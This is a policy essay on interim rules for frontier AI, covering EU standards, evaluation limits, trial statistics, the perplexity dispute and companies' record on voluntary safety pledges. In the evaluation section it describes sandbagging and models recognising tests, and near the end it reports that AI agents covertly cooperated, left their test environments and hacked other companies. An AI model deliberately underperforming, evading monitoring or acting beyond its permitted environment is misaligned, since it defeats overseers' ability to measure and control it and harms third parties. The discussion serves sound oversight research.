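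Anthropic proposes letting private evaluators do much of the work, funded by the government or a common industry fund. This would help an agency that can't hire enough engineers, but the company concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Under its proposal, developers would have six months to engage an evaluator. A few good evaluators could probably handle the small number of companies above the thresholds, but they would have little time left for anyone else.

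An early law can avoid much of the risk of locking in poor methods if it states the required result and leaves the test to agency guidance. That risk was Anthropic's main reason for preferring disclosure in 2025. Congress might, for example, require a developer to show that its model does not give novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, while the agency decides which trials count as evidence. If researchers find a better trial, the agency can adopt it without a new statute. Anthropic also wants the agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers.

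But agencies can be slow too. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. If an AI agency took as long to define "substantial help," developers wouldn't know what counted while the rule was supposed to be protecting people. Congress could reduce that danger by writing a rough definition into the law that applied until the agency produced a better one, and by making every approved test expire after a year unless the agency renewed it.

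## How far off agreed standards and evaluation methods are

Several standards already exist for how a company organises its safety work, but there is no agreed method for testing whether a particular frontier model is too dangerous to release, and no credible date for one. Researchers keep building better tests, but some kinds of test are harder to trust now than they were two years ago. The interim proposals all assume that agreed standards and reliable tests will eventually arrive, which is right for the organisational standards but uncertain for the tests.

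### Europe's first harmonised standard

The European Union is the best guide to how long AI standards take to develop, because it set deadlines for them. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, states many duties in general terms. For example, the Act treats software for ranking job applicants as "high-risk", so a company that sells it must make it appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't specify a percentage. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide such details.

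The European Commission starts the process by asking two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard. Experts from the national standards bodies, many of them company employees, write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. If the draft passes, the Commission checks that it fits the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. They can still act against the company, but they must show what it did wrong.

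The European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to a first standard, EN 18286:2026. This was 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. The other standards were still in development.

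The EU has postponed legal duties under its AI Act, citing the missing standards as one reason. An amending law of May 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for recruitment software and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

A company that follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, has documented procedures, people responsible for them and a way of correcting mistakes. These are useful, but they were probably the easiest part to agree on, since other industries have had quality management standards for decades. A company can have all of them and still rely on a bad test. The hypothetical Northgate, for example, could probably meet such a standard with its fifty biology questions.

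Standards for general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models, are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one. If it did so in January 2027 and the first result took another 41 months, it would arrive in June 2030. This estimate is crude, because the committees have more practice now but would also have to standardise tests that researchers do not yet agree on.

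On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, since the standards committees write texts with legal effects. More openness could slow the committees a little, but early outside scrutiny might also reduce objections at the end.

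### The code of practice as a bridge

Under the AI Act's own interim rule for general-purpose models, a provider may, until a harmonised standard exists, rely on a code of practice to show that it is meeting its duties. A provider that does not sign the code has to show this another way.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Campaigners complained that this gave the companies privileged access, but the companies did not write the text. Drafting began at the end of September 2024, and the code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

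Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of these. Signatories must write a safety framework and assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, usually involve independent outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable and must explain its decision.

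The "state of the art" wording lets the duty keep up with research without an amendment, which Anthropic wanted from a disclosure law too. It also requires a company to use the best available test, even if that test is poor.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

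This arrangement is stricter than the four forms of interim rule that companies have mostly offered in the United States. Independent experts wrote the code at a public authority's request, companies chose whether to sign, and a binding law applies to those that did not. However, European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives a company the presumption that it is complying, so the Commission is too generous when it calls the code a practical tool comparable to one.

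| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Standards requested | May 2023 | Not by October 2026 |
| Deadline | April 2025, then August 2025 | None |
| Standards published by October 2026 | One, on quality management | None |
| Official stopgap | None | Code of practice, July 2025 |
| Duties apply | From December 2027 or August 2028, after postponement | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

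The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute.

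The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by a year or more while it waited for standards, but the duties for which it used a code started on time. The comparison isn't perfect, because high-risk systems come from thousands of companies in many industries, and a code for them would have been much harder to write than one that a few dozen developers could discuss. Still, it suggests that a legislature can put a binding duty in place before the standards are ready, provided that somebody writes a decent stopgap.

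The code's requirements were still unsettled after companies signed it. In October 2026, DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret just one commitment, the eighth. That commitment requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is sound. The report includes a detailed checklist for making these decisions. The White House accord of September 2026 covers many of the same responsibilities. Rule writers in the EU and the US have found it easier to agree on who should be responsible for a test than on what the test should be.

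### What CAISI and ISO have produced

The American and international bodies have also made more progress on procedure. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and accredited firms can certify that a company meets them. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. The certificate covers its management system, so it is not evidence that any particular Claude model is safe. In 2025, ISO and the IEC added a standard on assessing how AI systems affect people and another for the firms that certify AI management. Their joint committee has worked on guidance for testing AI.

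CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, and mostly writes voluntary guidance. The institute issued drafts in 2024 and 2025 on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing powerful models. In January 2026, CAISI issued a draft on how to choose automated benchmarks, run them and report the results. These benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark.

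Two laboratories can get quite different scores from the same model if one gives it ten attempts at each problem and the other gives it one, or if only one lets it use a web browser. Common reporting rules would make these differences in testing visible, but Hassabis's standards body or a government agency would still have to decide what score makes a model too dangerous to release.

### Why tests fall behind

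The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. More money and staff would fix only some of the causes of this gap.

One obstacle to agreed evaluation methods is saturation, which happens when a model does too well on a test for the test to measure its ability. If a model solves five of 40 hacking puzzles, the testers can be fairly confident that it is a poor hacker. If it solves all 40, they can't tell whether its skill is slightly or far beyond what the test can measure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests it used to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees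 instead. None of them thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. These employees knew the model well, but a survey of 16 people who work for the developer is a weak basis for a standard.

Testers can write harder tasks, but these cost more because testers usually pay skilled people to attempt each task to find out how difficult it is. If each of 50 tasks takes an expert a month, and three experts try each one, that is about 24,000 hours of work, or $2.4 million at $100 an hour. The developer may well have released two new models before the experts finish. METR has more experience of this work than almost anyone. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to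 measure.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left in an open file. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took an early look at Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because the model wrote so often that it was probably being tested. A model that behaves well in such a test might behave equally well elsewhere, or it might be responding to the clues. Testers can make scenarios more realistic by building them from records of real use. That helps with common situations, but few records exist of people trying to build a pathogen with a model's help.

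A third difficulty is interpreting a model's failure on a test. The model may lack the ability, or testers may not have found the right way to bring it out, a process researchers call elicitation. A different prompt, more time, better software tools or a little extra training can turn a failure into a success. The model might also be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

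In December 2025, researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a game that tested whether anyone could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to sandbag on certain tests. Another team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging but could not do so reliably. Asking the models questions didn't help much, because they convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training on correct answers did recover the hidden ability, sometimes after a single example, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, which made them look as if they had been. The results show that a low score may reveal very little about what a model can do if it is sandbagging. They don't show that commercial models sandbag, because the researchers had trained these models to do it.

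Better access to a company does not remove these problems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If specialists with access to the internal data are this unsure, a standards committee is unlikely to agree soon on a method for interpreting it.

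Tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has demonstrated the ability, so saturation and elicitation are not concerns. An interim rule can therefore already require a company to stop and add safeguards when a test finds a specific dangerous ability, but the methods needed to certify a model as safe based on a good test result do not yet exist.

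### How many clean trials are enough

Statistics sets a further limit on what a clean result can prove, even with a perfectly honest model and no saturation. Suppose a safeguard fails in a fraction p of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

A tester who has seen no failures wants the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with that result. By convention, this is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

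p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 100 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. If one of the three million trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to one in a million.

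Whether a failure rate of one in a million is necessary depends on how many attempts people make. If criminals make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, they would succeed about ten times a year at a failure rate of one in 1,000, and about once a century at one in a million.

Three million trials may be affordable if they are automated. They would cost $30,000 if a computer can send a request to a chatbot and mark the reply for one cent. If each trial is a long task for an AI agent and costs $10, the total would be $30 million, and the developer would have to spend it again for the next model. Running three million trials with people is not feasible. If Northgate recruits 100 novices and none of them completes the laboratory tasks with the model's help, it can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 3%. That would still allow up to 30 successes if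 1,000 similar people tried in earnest.

Besides resembling real use, the trials have to be independent. Testers can easily produce three million requests by writing 1,000 questions and having a computer reword each one 3,000 times. But if the safeguard tends to catch either every version of a question or none, those requests amount to about 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is three in 1,000. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, three million trials without a failure are good evidence only about its behaviour in tests.

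Engineers in other fields also deal with failures too rare to measure directly. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers don't fly the three billion hours needed to prove this, so engineers study the parts separately and add backups. AI developers could do something similar. If a model answers fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those answers, both fail on fewer than one in a million requests. Testing each safeguard separately would take thousands of trials instead of millions. But the filter has to be good at catching the specific answers that the model failed to refuse. A strangely worded request might fool both, especially if the developer built the filter from the same model. Testing how often the safeguards fail together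 is also difficult, because such failures should be rare.

A standard could require companies to report how many trials they ran, how they chose those trials, and the upper limit the results place on how often the behavior occurs. This would require no new science, and it would stop a company from presenting 200 trials without the behavior as proof that it almost never happens.

### The dispute over perplexity

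If direct tests of danger are this difficult, companies might agree on something easier to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures this loss on a collection of its own internal source code, and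 GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company did not.

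Perplexity avoids several of the problems with direct tests. It is a single number that can keep falling for a long time, so it does not saturate like a set of 40 puzzles. Testers don't have to pay experts for a month to find out how hard the task is. They read off the probabilities the model assigns to a text, so there is less need to find the right prompt. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, long before release, so a limit could apply before a dangerous model is finished.

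Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good results on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

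Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit on loss set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including models that reason through hard problems step by step. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so loss may follow progress more closely now. But a limit also has to work in years when companies find other ways to improve their models, and a limit on pretraining would give them a reason to look for those ways.

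Kaplan worries that if a safety limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that a model will learn to pursue something its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. It is hard to say how large this effect would be, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning heavily.

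A company could also cheat by changing how it trains the model. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that such changes could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost. Compared with a hacking test, a perplexity test gives the model less opportunity to hide its ability but gives the company more opportunity to hide it.

Even honest companies would struggle to compare their numbers. They split text into tokens differently, and an average per token depends on how long the tokens are. They also train on different data, so a text unlike one model's training data may resemble much of another's. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token and using the same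 text for every company are routine fixes that would solve part of the problem. The text would have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it. OpenAI's internal code would therefore be unsuitable, because OpenAI already has it.

The two companies' positions are closer than these objections suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are closer than loss to what people fear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives some figures of this kind, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

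But Kaplan's additions bring back the problems that made perplexity attractive. A measure of overall ability can saturate, and a model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability. Even with unusually good access, METR could not settle on one interpretation of much of the evidence about AI research at Anthropic. A limit based on these measures would target the right thing, but two companies could disagree in good faith about whether either had crossed it.

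For now, loss would work better as a trigger for further testing than as a limit. If a new model's loss fell below an agreed level, its developer would have to run the slower, more expensive tests before continuing. A model that improved through reinforcement learning would not trigger these tests, so the developer would also need to run them at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months. Someone outside the companies would have to keep the secret text, measure the loss and check that nobody had made a model look worse than it was. OpenAI has not proposed anyone to do this.

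## Whether companies keep safety rules that nobody enforces

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary safety promises, especially those that were easy to keep. When a promise seemed likely to become hard to keep, the leading companies usually rewrote it before it could constrain them. Agreed tests may be years away, so these promises could govern frontier AI for a long time. There is now enough evidence to judge how well companies keep them.

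### How the 2023 promises fared

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws into whether the company offers bounties at all and whether its bounty programme covers AI systems. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

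The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on their promise to mark AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. Companies that make no images or sound passed automatically, which raised the average. The eight that do averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other promise. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

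The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Their next lowest average was 34%, for offering bounties to outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its commitment, but the company may still have kept it. A company may guard its weights well and have sound reasons not to publish how. The low score for bounties is harder to excuse, because a company that offers a reward needs to publicize it to attract many reports.

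The researchers were also generous with some of the credit. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The promise was too vague for a stricter test, so they gave credit for any constructive step.

The study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. The Forum may have helped its members comply, or the companies that joined may already have had the largest safety teams. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report what they have done differently six months after signing, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

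### The Seoul deadline

The 2024 Seoul commitments are easier to score because the safety frameworks were due by a fixed date, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frameworks in early 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, so ten of the original 16 signatories had published one. Of the other six, IBM and Samsung had published something related but narrower, while Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati laboratory, had published nothing that METR counted.

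The Seoul text required companies to publish a framework and specified what it should contain. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that later challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, graded the 16 companies on whether their documents contained everything required. Ten fell short in some respect, and six of those received an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency, summarises the Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short.

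The deadline clearly had some effect. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the last ten days or so before it, after having more than eight months to do so. A fixed date, a public summit and a short list of names were enough to get most signatories to publish a framework. But Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, and they suffered no penalty beyond bad grades.

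### What the latest index measures

Those grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. The institute collected the evidence up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

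Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition.

These grades compare companies with the reviewers' idea of good practice, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for instance, never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute also campaigns for binding rules, and it chose the panel, which includes the founder of a group that lobbies for AI regulation. A reviewer who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would have given higher grades. The underlying facts are more useful than the grades. Notably, no company had run a trial of whether its flagship model helps people do dangerous work, the kind of trial that the more ambitious version of Northgate promised and then cancelled.

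The panel's main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Looking at particular promises helps show whether that is fair.

### Promises kept and missed

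In May 2025, Anthropic kept an important safety rule that it had set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required the ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. When the company finished Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model had this ability, so it turned on the safeguards as a precaution. They included filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

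Anthropic credits the policy for this. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, calls such commitments a "forcing function" that gets many departments to work on the same thing. Anthropic is praising its own rule, but the explanation is plausible, because engineers are more likely to finish a filter on time if the release depends on it.

The example deserves limited weight for two reasons. First, Anthropic had made the rule easier to meet earlier that month by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Second, the rule let the company release the model once the safeguards were ready, and a promise is much harder to keep when it would mean not releasing the model at all.

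Google's record on documentation is less good. In 2023 it promised to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety tests. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model. The promise did not say how soon a report had to appear, so it is hard to call this a breach. Still, people deciding whether to rely on the model during those three weeks had no safety report from Google to consult.

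xAI missed a date that it had set for itself. It met the Seoul deadline with a draft and said that a finished version would follow within three months. The next version came out in August 2025, about three months late. By then, xAI had also softened the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the two versions and finds that "would" had become "may" throughout. In February, xAI committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August, it said only that it might show outside testers unredacted documents and might notify the police.

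### Promises rewritten

A company that openly changes a promise before it takes effect has not broken it. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company publishes its reasons. But a company can also use this freedom to escape a rule that is about to cost it money.

| Promise | What happened | Kept, missed or revised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards at a set level of ability | Turned on in May 2025 | Kept, after narrowing the security standard |
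| Google: reports on significant new models | First document about three weeks after release | Late, though no deadline applied |
| xAI: finished framework within three months | Took about six months | Missed |
| Mistral and Zhipu: framework by February 2025 | None by June 2026 | Missed |
| OpenAI: fixed safeguards for high-risk models | Clause on rivals added in April 2025 | Revised |
| Google DeepMind: thresholds that ignore rivals | Clause on rivals added in version 3 | Revised, with little explanation |
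| Anthropic: no dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Replaced in February 2026 | Revised, with published reasons |

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

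Google DeepMind made a similar change. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the third version of its framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The revision also removed figures from a threshold. The second version set the threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the third refers only to "historical rates". A model that had doubled the pace of research would plainly have crossed the old threshold, but the company could argue that it had not crossed the new one. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to decide.

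The study's authors are careful about what this means. A company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or may have learned that an early threshold was a bad one. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell learning from backsliding. (One of the authors is Simeon Campos, who had criticised scaling policies since 2023, so he may have been readier than most to suspect backsliding.)

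If companies' safety frameworks let them relax a safeguard when a rival does, one company's lapse can release all the others. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of dropping a costly safeguard on their own in a given year. The chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one drops it, which would permit the other four to follow. Each company therefore has a 41% chance of either dropping its safeguard or being permitted to, compared with 10% if the promises were unconditional.

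These clauses allow companies to relax their safety rules when competitors do but don't require it, and OpenAI's conditions would slow a chain of companies relaxing their rules in response to one another. Even so, one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute saw the problem in every developer's framework, writing that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Companies include the clauses because a company that makes an unconditional promise can lose customers without making the world much safer. The clauses would be unnecessary if the same rules bound every company at once.

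### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most discussed revision is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

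Anthropic's old promise to stop already had an exception. If a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would then add little risk.

Version 3 reverses this. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A reviewer for the institute's index described the new position as a mere "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. As recently as August 2025, Anthropic had written that the policy would evolve while "maintaining this fundamental commitment to safety".

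Anthropic published its reasons. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also found that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards it had planned for more capable models looked impossible for one company to put in place without government help, and governments had done less than it had hoped.

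The argument about pace is strong if the other developers are less careful and close behind. It is weaker for a company in the lead, which can wait for a while without losing its position. Version 3 partly reflects this by making a delay depend on the company being ahead. Given Karpf's view that Anthropic was winning the race and Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents, an outsider could reasonably say that both halves of the test were already met. But Anthropic's leaders decide whether the test is met, and nobody can appeal against their decision.

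One of the institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It did harm trust, because the pause was the part of the policy that people cited when they argued that voluntary rules could restrain a company. But a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so, and Anthropic did so by revising the policy. If it had kept the old wording and ignored it when the time came, regulators and the public would have been relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

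Anthropic has replaced the pause with regular risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals with target dates. The record so far is mixed. By 2 April 2026, the company had selected and begun two ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how long it should keep user data for safety purposes. On 5 May, it announced it would not set a further goal on data. It also moved the target for the first phase of the security projects from 15 May to 30 September so that the same staff could work on more basic security improvements first.

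That may well have been the right decision, since a good security team should fix basic weaknesses before designing new defenses. But Anthropic announced it ten days before the goal was due, and a company could give an equally sensible explanation every time it was about to miss a date. Anthropic's public log of changes is better than what Google DeepMind provides because readers can count the postponements, but it doesn't limit how many the company can make.

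A simple notice period could let companies correct mistakes in their safety rules while preventing them from rewriting a threshold the week a model crosses it. For example, a company might have to give 90 days' notice before weakening a rule, and the old rule would still apply to any model already in training. A disclosure law could require this without specifying what the thresholds should be.

### What the frameworks required before the 2026 incidents

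In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their test environments and hacked other companies. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before the attack on Hugging Face. It is difficult to find a published rule that OpenAI or Anthropic broke, although the incidents look like failures of voluntary safety rules.

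The 2023 and 2024 pledges included a good deal about protecting a model's weights from theft and very little about keeping a model inside its test environment. The companies' own frameworks concentrated on release. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model with "High" abilities needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needed them during development. An experimental model that was good at hacking, but below the "Critical" level, could therefore be tested without most of the protections it would have needed as a product.

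Where frameworks discussed loss of control, they mostly described research. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for measures against it was 6%, the lowest in the area of risk reduction. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe, but did not explain how. OpenAI described how a safe model ought to behave, but did not give measurable thresholds or say how it would achieve that behavior.

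Shortly before the attack, the Future of Life Institute reported in its index that only OpenAI had explained how its outside tests related to internal use, and that OpenAI had finished those tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute recommended doing the tests first. The index covered evidence up to 3 June, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The incidents mainly showed that a rule was missing. The companies' rules did not cover hacking by their own agents, although the companies were best placed to know that the agents could do it. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI also failed to follow its internal policies. Whether or not the state proves this, a study that counts kept promises would not have predicted the attack, because a company can keep every promise it made without having made one about the danger.

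California's SB 53 now addresses part of the gap because the frameworks it requires must cover internal use. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies have made safety promises for only a few years, but two older industries have done so for decades. Each started after a disaster that threatened to bring much stricter regulation.

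In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies lost the public's trust and expected new laws. In 1988 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to accept the programme's principles and follow its codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. Members reported on their own progress. During the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspection or expel anyone for failing to comply.

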